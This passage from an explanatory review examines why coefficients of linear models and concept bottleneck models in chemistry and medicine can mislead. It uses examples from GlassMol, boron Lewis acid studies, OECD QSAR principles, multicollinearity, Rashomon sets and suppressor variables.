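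In another check, they changed a single concept in a small neural network that predicts solubility. They chose two similar molecules, diphenylamine and RTI 17, and raised the logP of the first to that of the second. The predicted log S fell from −3.65 towards −4.08, meaning lower solubility, as chemists would expect. However, they count a molecule as soluble if its log S is above −4, yet describe diphenylamine as insoluble and RTI 17 as soluble, which is backwards. Their description implies that a higher logP makes a molecule soluble, which contradicts their claim that the result is consistent with expert conclusions. The model behaved correctly, and the error is in their wording.

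Data preparation can also change what a coefficient means. For solubility, the language model proposed pKa, a measure of how readily an acid gives up a proton, but returned no value for 13% of the molecules because pKa applies only to acids. Zhang and colleagues set the missing values to 100, far above water's value of about 14, to mark these molecules as very weak acids or non-acids. This improved the predictions. In a linear model, though, values this far from the rest strongly affect the slope. The coefficient would therefore largely reflect whether a molecule has a pKa value, rather than the effect of acid strength, which a chemist might expect it to describe.

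### Two molecules in GlassMol

GlassMol, from March 2026, has better predictive results. Rivera and colleagues tested their 40-concept model on 13 datasets that cover how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs and whether they are toxic. They used two kinds of network to estimate the concepts and compared each with the same network without the concept layer. With a small language model trained on chemical notation, adding the concept layer raised the average AUC from 0.732 to 0.789, with gains on every dataset. With a graph network, the average rose only from 0.766 to 0.778. AUC rose on nine datasets, stayed the same on one and fell on three. The largest drop, from 0.790 to 0.695, was on predicting whether a compound blocks hERG, an ion channel in the heart.

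These figures show that a linear head on named concepts does not have to reduce accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about what causes GlassMol's gain. GlassMol learns from 40 computed chemical properties as well as the target, while the baseline networks learn only from the target. The gain could come from this extra chemical information rather than from requiring the final prediction to pass through it. A linear model fitted directly to the 40 properties would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper does not include one.

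Rivera and colleagues state that the gains are largest on the toxicity tasks, and suggest that they arise because concepts help the model focus on the parts of a molecule that make it toxic. Their results do not show the largest gains on toxicity tasks. With the language model, the average gain is 0.042 on the three toxicity datasets and 0.062 on the other ten. With the graph network, there is an average loss of 0.021 on the toxicity datasets and an average gain of 0.021 on the others.

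Rivera and colleagues checked GlassMol against chemistry using concepts' contributions to single predictions instead of coefficients. They chose two drugs and compared the concepts that contributed most with the parts of the molecule that TopoPool, another neural network method, marks as important. When the graph version of GlassMol predicted famciclovir's absorption from the gut, the top concepts were an aniline group, aromatic nitrogens and tertiary amines, in line with TopoPool. The language-model version relied almost entirely on the aniline group, which contributed ten times as much as the next concept. When the graph version predicted liver injury from mitomycin C, the top concepts were a methoxy group, carbonyl oxygens and a piperazine group. Rivera and colleagues call these known metabolic liabilities and conclude that the model matches medicinal chemists' intuition.

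Two molecules are a small sample for a study with 1,040 coefficients (13 datasets, two kinds of network and 40 coefficients per model). The paper also calls TopoPool's output the ground truth, although that output comes from a learned model. Agreement with TopoPool shows that two models give weight to similar parts of a molecule, but both could be wrong about the cause of liver injury.

The piperazine group is also a doubtful match. Piperazine is a ring of six atoms with two nitrogens opposite each other. Mitomycin C has no separate ring of this kind, but it has a three-membered ring fused to a five-membered one, and the outer edge of this pair has six atoms with nitrogens in the same positions. A program that searches for the pattern could count this as piperazine, which may be why the concept contributed. A chemist who checks the list of concepts without drawing the molecule would be judging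 a group that the molecule does not contain in the usual sense.

When Rivera and colleagues added random errors to the concept values used to train GlassMol, its predictions hardly got worse. They take this as a sign that the model learns meaningful patterns from imperfect labels. That may be right, since random errors in both directions tend to cancel out over many molecules, so the network could still learn to estimate the true properties. But the same result would appear if the predictions did not depend much on how accurately the scores measured the named concepts. This could happen because GlassMol trains its two stages jointly, which can let information about the target into the scores.

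One could tell these explanations apart by training the model on the noisy values and then comparing its scores with the correct RDKit values. If the scores are accurate, the errors in the noisy values cancelled out. If the scores are poor but the predictions are still good, the predictions depend on something other than the named properties. Rivera and colleagues report only how well the model predicts the target.

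GlassMol also works better with concepts chosen by GPT-4 than with concepts chosen at random. In the purely linear image models in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, random strings did almost as well, but the comparison is not direct because GlassMol estimates its concepts with a non-linear network. The advantage of GPT-4's choice does not establish that each score keeps its meaning, because some sets of chemical properties hold more information than others.

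### Boron compounds and Hammett's theory

Comparing coefficients with theory is more demanding when the theory predicts more than their signs. In *Constructing and explaining machine learning models for chemistry*, Fenogli, Grimaud and Vuilleumier (2025) studied boron compounds that act as Lewis acids, which accept a pair of electrons from another molecule. They used quantum chemistry to calculate each compound's fluoride ion affinity, the energy released when it binds a fluoride ion, as the measure of its acidity. Each of the four families of compounds has its own core, and compounds within a family differ in the groups attached to it.

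In 1937, Louis Hammett proposed that a group attached to a benzene ring has a characteristic electronic effect, σ, which chemists can measure once, on benzoic acid, and reuse for other reactions. A positive σ means that the group pulls electrons away from the ring. The value depends on the group's position, so there is one constant for the meta position, σ_m, and another for the para position, σ_p, directly opposite the reacting part. Hammett's theory predicts that the effect on reactivity is linear in σ. The coefficients should be positive because a boron atom with fewer electrons around it should accept an electron pair more readily.

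For boron compounds with three benzene-type rings and groups only at these two positions, Fenogli and colleagues found

affinity = 243 σ_m + 91 σ_p + 351

in kilojoules per mole, and the equation explains 91% of the variance. Both signs are right and the relationship is close to linear. It also breaks down where chemists would expect it to. Groups at the ortho position, next to the reacting part, get in the way physically as well as electronically, and Hammett's constants do not cover them. When the researchers added compounds with ortho groups, the share of variance explained fell to 63%. The values of σ come from experiments on other molecules, so nobody could have tuned them to fit these data.

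To cover all positions, Fenogli and colleagues described each group with further numbers for its size and electronic effects. For the family they call ONO, linear models with 36 such features reached an average error of about 6 kJ/mol on affinities of around 450 kJ/mol. They consider this to be in line with Hammett's theory, but it supports a weaker claim than the first equation does. With 13 possible groups at each of three positions and about 12 features per position, a linear model can assign almost any effect to each group at each position, whether or not the effect follows the σ scale. The good fit shows that effects from different positions roughly add up, which is only part of what the theory predicts.

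The researchers interpret the coefficients of a different set of models. Correlated features make coefficients hard to interpret, so they first reduced the features to twelve that were largely uncorrelated. The table gives the average errors in kJ/mol. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees.

| Features | Compounds | Linear model | Gradient boosting | Coefficients interpreted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
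| 126 general and Hammett-type | ONO family | 5.4 | – | No |
| 36 Hammett-type | ONO family | about 6 | – | No |
| 12 Hammett-type | ONO family | 15.3 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 12 quantum-chemical | All four families | 20.9 | 14.6 | Yes |

The readable linear model for the ONO family has almost three times the error of the best model. Gradient boosting on the same twelve features has less than half the linear model's error, so the linear form fails to capture much of the predictive information in these features. Fenogli and colleagues call good predictive performance a prerequisite for interpretation, but they accept reasonably good performance for these reduced models. As a check, they shuffled the values of one feature at a time in the gradient boosting model and recorded how much worse the predictions became. The Hammett constants ranked highest by this measure too, with σ_p slightly ahead of σ_m.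 In the three-ring family, the order is reversed. The researchers use both rankings as design advice, suggesting that chemists start with the para position to tune an ONO compound and the meta position to tune a three-ring compound.

Fenogli and colleagues handled coefficients in three ways in their model with quantum-chemical features, such as the charge on the boron atom. A large coefficient on the number of core electrons made no chemical sense, and they called it "likely an artifact" because this number mainly identifies which family a compound belongs to. The coefficients on boron's charge and on the molecule's overall electronegativity (its tendency to attract electrons) were large and plausible, so they accepted them as important. They then found that electronegativity mattered somewhat more than charge, especially within the ONO family. This was unexpected because chemists usually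 regard fluoride affinity as a measure of acidity dominated by attraction between charges. They treated this disagreement as a discovery and concluded that these compounds are "soft" acids, governed more by their orbitals than by charge.

Each decision is defensible on its own, and the researchers give a specific reason for rejecting the first coefficient. But if researchers treat an expected coefficient as confirmation, an odd one as an artefact and a surprising one as new chemistry, no coefficient can count as evidence against the model. The surprising result would be more convincing with a rule set before fitting, such as excluding any feature that mainly identifies the family.

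Coefficients that work for the compounds a model was trained on can also fail for others whose acidity rests on the same basic chemistry. Fenogli and colleagues trained a linear model with the full set of quantum-chemical features on the ONO family and applied it to the related NNN family. The predictions were in the right order, with a correlation of 0.96, but were off by 188 kJ/mol on average. Removing features that differed between the families or had little to do with affinity reduced the error to 13.6 kJ/mol. The researchers chose which features to remove by watching the error on the NNN compounds, so this figure is optimistic. With the same selected features, the error on the three-ring family was 759 kJ/mol, larger than the affinities themselves.

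### Coefficients that shape the concepts

In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), researchers use coefficients earlier in the process, to find concepts for a CBM that predicts traumatic brain injury in children from doctors' notes. Each concept is a question about a note, such as whether it mentions head trauma. The researchers first list the terms in each note and fit a linear model to these terms. They then give the terms with the largest coefficients to a language model, which proposes a concept that groups related ones, such as "head injury" and "skull trauma".

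The instructions to the language model include a rule of thumb that a large positive coefficient means mentions of the term go along with a high risk of brain injury, and a negative coefficient means a lower risk. The rule is about mentions in the note. A doctor may write down a symptom because the child has it, or because the doctor already suspects a brain injury and has looked for it. Medical knowledge about the symptom supports an expectation only about the first case, so a coefficient with the expected sign may partly reflect what doctors choose to record.

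This procedure also changes what a later comparison can show. Because researchers ask the language model for cohesive concepts, terms that fit together medically are more likely to end up in the final model than terms with puzzling coefficients. A clinician who then finds the concepts sensible is judging a list that the language model has already filtered in a similar way, using its own medical knowledge.

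### What regulators ask for

Regulators have had to decide how much an explanation of this kind should count, because they use QSARs to judge chemicals that nobody has fully tested. OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) lists five things that should accompany a model:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact property that the model predicts and how laboratories measure it
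2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability, meaning the kinds of chemicals for which the predictions are reliable
4. suitable measures of how well the model fits its data, how robust it is and how well it predicts
5. a mechanistic interpretation of the model, if possible

The fourth item combines three measures. Goodness-of-fit measures how well the model matches the data used to build it. Robustness measures how stable its performance is when the developers leave out some of those data. Predictivity measures how well the model predicts results for chemicals that were not used to build it. The notes to the principles emphasize that the first two are internal measures, distinct from external validation.

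Only the fifth item is qualified with "if possible". The OECD explains that science cannot always supply a mechanism, that a model may have several mechanistic interpretations, and that a model without one can still be useful. The item is meant to make developers consider whether the inputs could plausibly be connected with the outcome, and document the answer. In its 2007 guidance, the OECD adds that consistency with existing knowledge makes a model's predictions more credible. It also warns that a mechanistic basis is unlikely if a model needs dozens of descriptors for a single prediction. This warning is relevant to GlassMol's 40 concepts.

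Under the OECD's scheme, meeting one of these requirements does not make up for falling short on another. AutoMolCo's blood-brain barrier model comes with a plausible interpretation of two coefficients, but linear models of this type have weak predictive power. The most accurate boron model predicts well within its family, but its 126 features make it hard to interpret. Its domain of applicability is also narrow, because the Hammett-type features work for only one family at a time.

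The OECD guidance also distinguishes two ways of arriving at a mechanism. In the a priori approach, developers choose descriptors before modelling because they expect them to drive the outcome. One example is an equation for how toxic certain chemicals are to fathead minnows, a small freshwater fish:

log LC₅₀ = −0.846 log K_ow − 1.39

LC₅₀ is the concentration that kills half the fish within 96 hours, and log K_ow is another name for logP. The equation covers only chemicals that act by accumulating in cell membranes, a mechanism that researchers had established in separate experiments on fish. Oilier chemicals should accumulate more and kill at lower concentrations, so the mechanism required a negative coefficient for log K_ow. In the a posteriori approach, developers select descriptors by how well they fit the data and look for a rationale afterwards. Many models combine the two approaches.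 In AutoMolCo, for example, the language model proposes concepts that seem relevant, a statistical procedure discards some, and the researchers then explain the remaining coefficients.

A reader cannot tell from the finished explanation whether the mechanism or the model came first. The guidance notes that developers often do not record the hypotheses they tried or their reasons for changing the training data. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a set of checklists for regulators, therefore calls for developers to state whether they determined the mechanism before or after modelling. It also lists the plausibility of the mechanism and the model's performance as separate items, and warns that performance figures are likely to be too high if information from the test chemicals influenced the choice of model.

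## Correlated concepts and unstable signs

The concepts that scientists list for a problem are often correlated. Heavier molecules tend to have more rotatable bonds, and a knee with bone spurs in one place usually has them in others. Statisticians call strong correlation among a model's inputs multicollinearity. It doesn't necessarily make predictions worse, but it can make the signs of coefficients depend on the sample or on a setting in the fitting software. A coefficient can then agree with domain knowledge in one analysis and contradict it in another that predicts almost as well.

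### Two overlapping concepts

Suppose a linear model predicts the severity of arthritis from two ratings, one for bone spurs on the thigh bone and one for bone spurs on the shin bone. All three variables have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The ratings have a correlation of r with each other, and their correlations with severity are R₁ for the thigh bone and R₂ for the shin bone. Least squares picks the coefficients w₁ and w₂ with the smallest average squared error, which requires

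w₁ + r w₂ = R₁

r w₁ + w₂ = R₂

This is the same accounting as in the solubility example, where a concept's marginal slope was its own coefficient plus a share of the others. In matrix notation the equations are Cw = R, where C holds the correlations among the concepts, so w = C⁻¹R. Written out, the solution is

w₁ = (R₁ − r R₂) / (1 − r²)

w₂ = (R₂ − r R₁) / (1 − r²)

The denominator is positive, so w₂ has the sign of R₂ − r R₁. The product r R₁ is the correlation the shin-bone rating would have with severity if the two were related only through the thigh-bone rating. If the actual correlation, R₂, is lower, then w₂ is negative, even though severity rises with both ratings.

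If r = 0.9, R₁ = 0.5 and R₂ = 0.4, then r R₁ is 0.45, and least squares gives coefficients of about 0.74 and −0.26. A radiologist who expects bone spurs to count towards severity wherever they occur would object to the negative sign. If R₂ were 0.46 instead, both coefficients would be positive.

A ridge penalty of strength α adds α to each diagonal entry of C, so the solution becomes w = (C + αI)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The table shows the effect on the example, along with one lasso fit. R² is the share of variance in severity that the model explains.

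| Method | Thigh bone | Shin bone | Sum of the two | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.74 | −0.26 | 0.47 | 0.263 |
| Ridge, α = 0.1 | 0.475 | −0.025 | 0.45 | 0.250 |
| Ridge, α = 0.2 | 0.38 | +0.05 | 0.43 | 0.239 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.240 |

The shin-bone coefficient changes sign at α = 0.125. The data are the same in every row and R² hardly differs, so the analyst's choice of penalty determines whether the sign matches what the radiologist expects.

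### Superconductors and glassy liquids

The same thing happens with real data. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* examines two physics datasets. The first has 21,263 superconducting materials, and the target is the temperature below which each material loses its electrical resistance. Its 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten summary statistics, such as the mean and range, for each of eight properties of those elements. The second has 40,000 particles in simulations of a liquid close to becoming a glass. The target is how far each particle moves on average, and the 60 features are six properties of its surroundings, such as local density, each averaged over ten distances.

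The researchers first fitted least-squares models to 500 bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the data with replacement. Each sample had ten data points per feature, a common size in practice. The weights' standard deviations were often at least as large as their means, so a scientist with only one sample could easily have found a weight with the opposite sign.

With 200 data points per feature, the weights became much steadier. The models also predicted well, with an R² on test data of 0.735 for the superconductors and 0.739 for the liquid, almost the same as on the training data. But the signs of the weights were no easier to interpret, because closely related features still had weights of opposite sign. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses are strongly correlated, and both are associated with the critical temperature in the same direction, but one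 had a positive weight and the other a negative weight.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures the random part of the problem. To calculate it for concept k, one predicts that concept from all the others by linear regression and takes the resulting R²ₖ:

VIFₖ = 1 / (1 − R²ₖ)

The variance of a least-squares coefficient on standardised data is roughly the model's unexplained variance times the VIF, divided by the number of data points. In the bone-spur example, the VIF is 1 / (1 − 0.81), or 5.3. With 100 knees, the shin-bone coefficient of −0.26 has a standard error of 0.20, and about 9% of samples would give it a positive sign. With 1,000 knees, the standard error is 0.06 and the sign is almost always negative.

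In the superconductor data, the weighted mean of the atomic radius has a VIF of around 10,000, which makes the standard error of its weight 100 times what it would be without the correlations. This feature also has one of the largest weights in the model, so ranking the features by weight would put it near the top even though it adds almost nothing the others don't already contain. The VIFs in the glass data are even higher.

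Analysts usually treat a VIF of 10 as the sign of a problem, though some prefer a threshold of 3 or even 2, according to the University of Virginia Library's *Addressing Multicollinearity*. The bone-spur model would pass the usual test. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 17* (2015) calls the threshold of 10 folklore with no known justification. The lecture also shows that checking concepts in pairs can miss collinearity. If a third variable is the average of two unrelated ones, its correlation with each is only about 0.7, yet the other two determine it completely. The same problem arises in a list of molecular concepts that includes the number of rings, the number of aromatic rings and the number of non-aromatic rings, because the first is the sum of the other two.

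### Why the opposite signs persist

The explanation in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* rests on splitting the features into uncorrelated combinations, called eigenmodes. With two standardised concepts, these are their sum and their difference. In the bone-spur example, the sum contributes the same amount to both coefficients:

(R₁ + R₂) / (2(1 + r)) = 0.9 / 3.8 ≈ 0.24

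The difference adds the following amount to the thigh-bone coefficient and subtracts it from the shin-bone coefficient:

(R₁ − R₂) / (2(1 − r)) = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5

Fitted together, the two ratings get weights of 0.74 and −0.26. The ratings rarely differ much, so their difference, divided by √2, has a variance of only 1 − r = 0.1, while their sum, scaled the same way, has a variance of 1.9. These variances are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Least squares divides by them, so a small gap between the ratings' correlations with the outcome produces large weights of opposite sign.

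When many features are similar, the combinations with the smallest eigenvalues have coefficients that alternate in sign from one feature to the next. The smallest eigenvalue is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the superconductor data and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the glass data. More data makes the estimates of these eigenvalues more precise but doesn't make the eigenvalues larger, so the alternating signs remain. Changing the weights along such a combination barely changes the predictions, so good accuracy doesn't show that the weights are well determined.

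*Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity* argues that correlation among the variables in a model doesn't cause wrong signs, and that researchers who find one should question their choice of model, since a missing variable can cause it. Sometimes the sign is right and the researcher has misread which variables are held fixed. Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, describes a model of auction prices for young racehorses in which the mother's prize money had a positive coefficient and her number of wins had a negative one. With prize money fixed, a mare with more wins earned less per race, so the negative sign makes sense.

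The shin-bone coefficient can also be right in this way. Among knees with the same thigh-bone rating, those with a higher shin-bone rating have lower severity on average, and a large enough sample would establish this. But a radiologist's knowledge rarely covers such a comparison. It is even harder to say what physics predicts for the mean atomic mass of a material when the geometric mean, range and standard deviation of the masses stay the same. In such cases, domain knowledge doesn't give an expected sign, and a scientist who uses the marginal association instead is checking the coefficient against a relationship that doesn't hold the other concepts fixed.

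### How penalties produce agreement

Ridge regression steadies the weights because it divides by the eigenvalue plus α instead of by the eigenvalue alone. In the bone-spur example, a penalty of 0.2 lowers the contribution of the sum only from 0.24 to 0.21, but it cuts the contribution of the difference from 0.5 to 0.17. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* also derives a limit on the VIF under ridge:

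VIF ≤ 1 / (4α)

The VIF of a feature is an average of λ / (λ + α)² over the eigenvalues λ, which is largest at λ = α, where it equals 1 / (4α). A penalty of α = 0.025 therefore keeps every VIF at or below 10. In the two physics datasets and five others, on subjects from wine quality to online news, the largest VIF followed a similar pattern and stayed close to 1 / (4α) over a middle range of penalties.

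A coefficient's sign can change with α even when the VIF is low. In the bone-spur example, the ridge VIF is 1.5 at α = 0.1 and 0.8 at α = 0.2. Both values are below all the usual thresholds, but the shin-bone coefficient is negative in one case and positive in the other.

As α grows, the ridge solution approaches R / α, so the coefficients become proportional to the marginal correlations. At α = 0.1, the ridge weights in both physics datasets already tended to have the same signs as the marginal correlations. Textbook statements such as "oily molecules dissolve poorly" usually describe marginal associations, so a strong ridge penalty can make the model agree with the textbook. A scientist may learn little more from this agreement than from a table of simple correlations.

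In Bayesian terms, ridge regression assumes that each coefficient is probably close to zero, which rules out huge weights of opposite sign unless the data strongly support them. This assumption can be defended as reasonable, but the analyst has to choose how strong to make it, and accuracy gives little guidance. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, varied α over several orders of magnitude in a model with 276 features. The relative sizes of the weights changed erratically while the accuracy stayed almost constant. The weights stabilized only when α was above about 0.1, where accuracy began to fall. Sharma and colleagues point out that earlier studies had used the penalty that predicted best.

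### What lasso and stepwise selection leave out

When inputs are highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one "fairly arbitrarily" and drop the others (*Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities*, 2019), and small changes in the training data can change which one it keeps. In the bone-spur example, the lasso keeps only the thigh-bone rating at any penalty between 0.026 and 0.5. At smaller penalties, the shin-bone rating enters with a negative coefficient. If the shin-bone rating had the higher correlation with severity in another sample, the lasso would select it first.

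The positive sign on the remaining concept is therefore partly due to the other concept's absence from the model. The lasso also doesn't reliably remove near-duplicates. Several of Sharma and colleagues' lasso models, which had three to seven features each, kept two features with a correlation of 0.99.

Stepwise selection adds or removes one concept at a time, often according to whether its coefficient is statistically significant. Starting from an empty model, it would add the thigh-bone rating first, for an R² of 0.25. Adding the shin-bone rating raises R² by only 0.013, an increase that is significant at the usual 5% level if there are more than about 220 knees. So a team with 100 knees would probably report one positive coefficient that makes sense, while a team with 1,000 would also report a negative one that needs explaining. The smaller study would look more consistent with medical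 knowledge only because it had less data. Significance tests on the final model are also unreliable after such a search because, as Kennedy warns, a specification cannot be tested impartially on data that helped to produce it.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

The four bone-spur models belong to what researchers call a Rashomon set, a collection of models that predict about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines the set as all models of a given class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. Analysts can end up with different models from the set because they measured or filtered the data differently, or chose different variables.

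For a least-squares model with standardised variables, the range of each coefficient within the set follows from the VIF. If the analyst tolerates a drop of ε in R², coefficient k can lie anywhere in the range

wₖ ± √(ε × VIFₖ)

*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) draws the set for two features as an ellipse, and this range is the ellipse's extent along one axis. In the bone-spur example, a drop of 0.02 in R² allows any shin-bone coefficient from −0.59 to +0.06. If the ratings were uncorrelated, the same drop would allow the coefficient to move by only 0.14 in either direction. For the atomic-radius feature with a VIF of 10,000, a drop of 0.001 in R² allows the weight to move by about 3 in either direction. A weight of 1 means one standard deviation of the target per standard deviation of the feature.

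Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, recommend reporting such ranges, which they call hacking intervals. By "hacking" they mean an honest researcher's choices among reasonable analyses. One kind of interval covers every model with a low enough loss, like the range above. Another covers an explicit list of choices, such as which variables to include or which outliers to remove. They also suggest comparing the interval with a whole literature's published results. If the interval is wide but the results all fall close together, researchers may share a bias towards one conclusion. The same may be true if reasonable analyses allow either sign for a coefficient but every paper reports the one in the textbook.

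Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, measured how much the apparent effect of a feature differs among good models. They used an automated system to train up to about 20 models of various types on each of 35 datasets, and kept those with an error within 5% of the best. For each of these models, they plotted a curve of the average prediction as one feature changes. They then averaged the curves, put a 95% confidence band around the average, and checked how much of the best model's curve fell inside the band. More than one model qualified on 29 datasets, and on 15 of these, less than 70% of the best model's curve fell inside. The figure was 49% for superconductor data and 54% for fish toxicity data.

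These figures show that the best model is often untypical, but not that effects change direction, since two curves can both rise and still be far apart. The measure also depends on the number of models. With two models, the band normally runs from one curve to the other, so it contains the best model's curve. With many models, the band around the average becomes narrow. This may partly explain why Cavus and colleagues found lower coverage on datasets where a larger share of the models qualified.

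In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained sets of ten CBMs with linear heads and kept those within roughly 1.5 percentage points of a reference model in both class and concept accuracy. They then counted the distinct concepts that appeared in the models' top-ten lists of most important concepts. If every model had the same top ten, the count would be ten. For models that differed only in their random starting point, it was 43 on animal photographs and 51 on bird photographs. With a training method that deliberately makes the models differ, the counts rose to 59 and 63. One model recognised beavers mainly by what they lack, such as stripes, while another relied on their chewing teeth and small size. The networks that estimate the concepts also differed between models, so correlation among the concepts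 explains only part of the variation in which concepts the models rely on.

Feng and colleagues see the variety as useful because an expert can choose the model whose concepts make the most sense without losing accuracy. They also warn that it can lead to cherry-picking, and suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting the whole set. Cherry-picking is especially a problem for validation, because if researchers choose the model that best fits domain knowledge, its agreement with that knowledge results from their choice.

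Models with near-equal accuracy can also broadly agree. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) draws 100 sets of coefficients from the Rashomon sets for two medical datasets. Many of the resulting effect curves follow a similar pattern, while some vary. A sign that holds throughout such a set is better supported than one from a single model, though a flaw in the data could still affect every model in the set.

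### Remedies and their costs

A simple check is to refit the linear head to many bootstrap samples and report how often each coefficient is positive. For a CBM, this takes little compute if the concept scores stay fixed, but it then misses any variation from retraining the network that produces them. It also measures only the instability that comes from limited data. With 10,000 knees, nearly every bootstrap sample would give the shin-bone coefficient a negative sign under least squares and a positive sign under a ridge penalty of 0.2. The check therefore has to cover a range of penalties as well as samples to be informative.

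Resampling can also help with selection. *Random lasso* (2011) starts from the observation that the lasso would probably pick different members of a correlated group in different datasets, so combining the picks could recover most of the group.

Another remedy is to interpret correlated concepts as a group. In the bone-spur table, the sum of the two coefficients stays between 0.40 and 0.47 whichever method the analyst uses. This sum is the change in predicted severity when both ratings rise by one standard deviation. A radiologist can check its sign with some confidence, but it gives no information about either bone separately.

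The elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, tends to keep or drop correlated concepts together and give them similar coefficients. But some correlated concepts really do have opposite effects. *Random lasso* gives the example of eating eggs, which involves two highly correlated variables with opposite effects on health, and argues that the elastic net can't estimate such effects properly. The group lasso selects whole groups of concepts, but the analyst has to know the groups beforehand, as *Trace Lasso* (2011) points out.

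Analysts can also replace the original concepts with uncorrelated combinations of them, but these may have no clear meaning. In Sharma and colleagues' glass data, the combination with the most variance was almost uncorrelated with particle movement. The second closely matched the local density, but the researchers found no clear physical interpretation for the next three.

*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* favours choosing fewer concepts as the remedy, but this can make predictions less accurate. In Sharma and colleagues' lasso models, the correlation between predicted and actual movement fell from 0.88 with all features to 0.74 with ten and 0.61 with five. Someone also has to decide which concepts to drop, and *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) notes that health researchers often want to keep every feature, because each has its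 own clinical meaning and may lead to a different recommendation. Dropping a concept because it gives another one an implausible sign can also introduce a new error, since the remaining coefficients then absorb part of its effect.

Sometimes knowledge of the subject suggests a better set of variables. In the racehorse study, the researchers could replace the mother's prize money and number of wins with her earnings per win. Kennedy suggests using the ratio of coffee and tea prices in a model of coffee sales when the two prices rise and fall together. Such changes work best before fitting, because otherwise researchers can keep adjusting the variables until the signs look right.

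The most direct solution is to collect data in which the concepts vary independently, as bulk and oiliness did in Hansch's esters. A chemist may be able to do this by making new compounds, though that takes extra laboratory work. A radiologist has to rely on existing records, which may include too few knees with spurs on only one bone to determine the sign.

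## Suppressors, confounders and missing concepts

With enough data, researchers can often settle the sign of a coefficient, but even a sign that holds in every sample can mislead them about cause and effect. A concept unrelated to the target can have a large, stable coefficient because it cancels noise in another concept. A concept's coefficient can also have the wrong sign because the model omits something else that affects the target.

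### Suppressors

Neuroscientists ran into the problem of noise cancelling when they used linear models to infer from brain recordings what a person was seeing or doing. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the simplest case. Let s be the signal that the model should recover, and let d be an unrelated disturbance, such as the heartbeat. One sensor picks up both and another picks up only the disturbance:

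x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Since x₁ − x₂ = s, a linear model with weights of 1 and −1 recovers the signal perfectly. The weights are equal in magnitude, even though x₂ contains no information about s. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, write out the general version, in which the signal and the disturbance can have any strength:

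x₁ = a₁s + d₁ρ

x₂ = d₂ρ

Here ρ is the disturbance. The weights that recover s are 1/a₁ for x₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂) for x₂, so the sign of the suppressor's weight depends on whether the disturbance moves the two measurements in the same direction or in opposite directions. In another example from Haufe and colleagues' 2013 paper, the uninformative sensor gets a positive weight, twice the informative sensor's. Including it raises the correlation between the model's output and the target from 0.83 to 0.92. The factor of two is partly due to units. Multiplying the weights of 1 and 2 by the sensors' standard deviations gives about 1.8 for the informative sensor and 0.8 for the suppressor, so standardising makes the suppressor look less important but still leaves it with a nonzero weight.

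Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is associated with high blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people, so a reading of 145 is stronger evidence of the disease in a 30-year-old than in a 70-year-old. If the healthy level rises by half a unit per year, the model predicts best by subtracting half a unit from the reading for each year of age, which gives age a negative coefficient.

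A doctor would be wrong to conclude from this that age protects against the disease, or to reject the model because most diseases become more common with age. The coefficient correctly describes patients with the same blood pressure, among whom the older ones are less likely to have the disease because age accounts for more of their reading. In the whole population, age and the disease are unrelated. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with a causal diagram in which two unrelated variables both influence a third, called a collider. Holding the collider fixed, as a regression does, creates an association between its causes.

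Pure suppressors are probably rare in CBMs, since people and language models propose concepts that seem related to the target. But a concept can be related to the target and also correct for noise in another concept, and its coefficient then reflects both roles. CBMs may also introduce shared noise, because one network usually estimates all the concept scores from the same input. An overexposed X-ray, for example, could push several scores up at once. A linear head trained on those scores could use one of them to cancel the error in another. A head trained independently on the true concept labels would not learn this correction.

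### Tests on data with known answers

In real data, nobody knows for certain which inputs are suppressors, so researchers have built artificial data to test how often weights mislead. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid. They placed the signal in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance in the upper left and upper right. They then fitted logistic regressions to distinguish two experimental conditions, and compared several measures with the signal's true pattern across the channels.

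| Measure for each channel | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weight, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weight, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weight, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation with the condition | 0.87 |
| Covariance with the condition or with the model's output | 0.96–0.99 |

All the fitted models had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were stable across the datasets, and a significance test would have found them different from zero. Haufe and colleagues stress that such weights don't indicate poor estimation, because they are needed to filter out the disturbance. The lasso doesn't solve the problem either, since a model limited to a few inputs can still perform best when one of them is a suppressor.

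The last row of the table contains their remedy. For a model with a single output, they multiply the weights w by the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σ:

a = Σw

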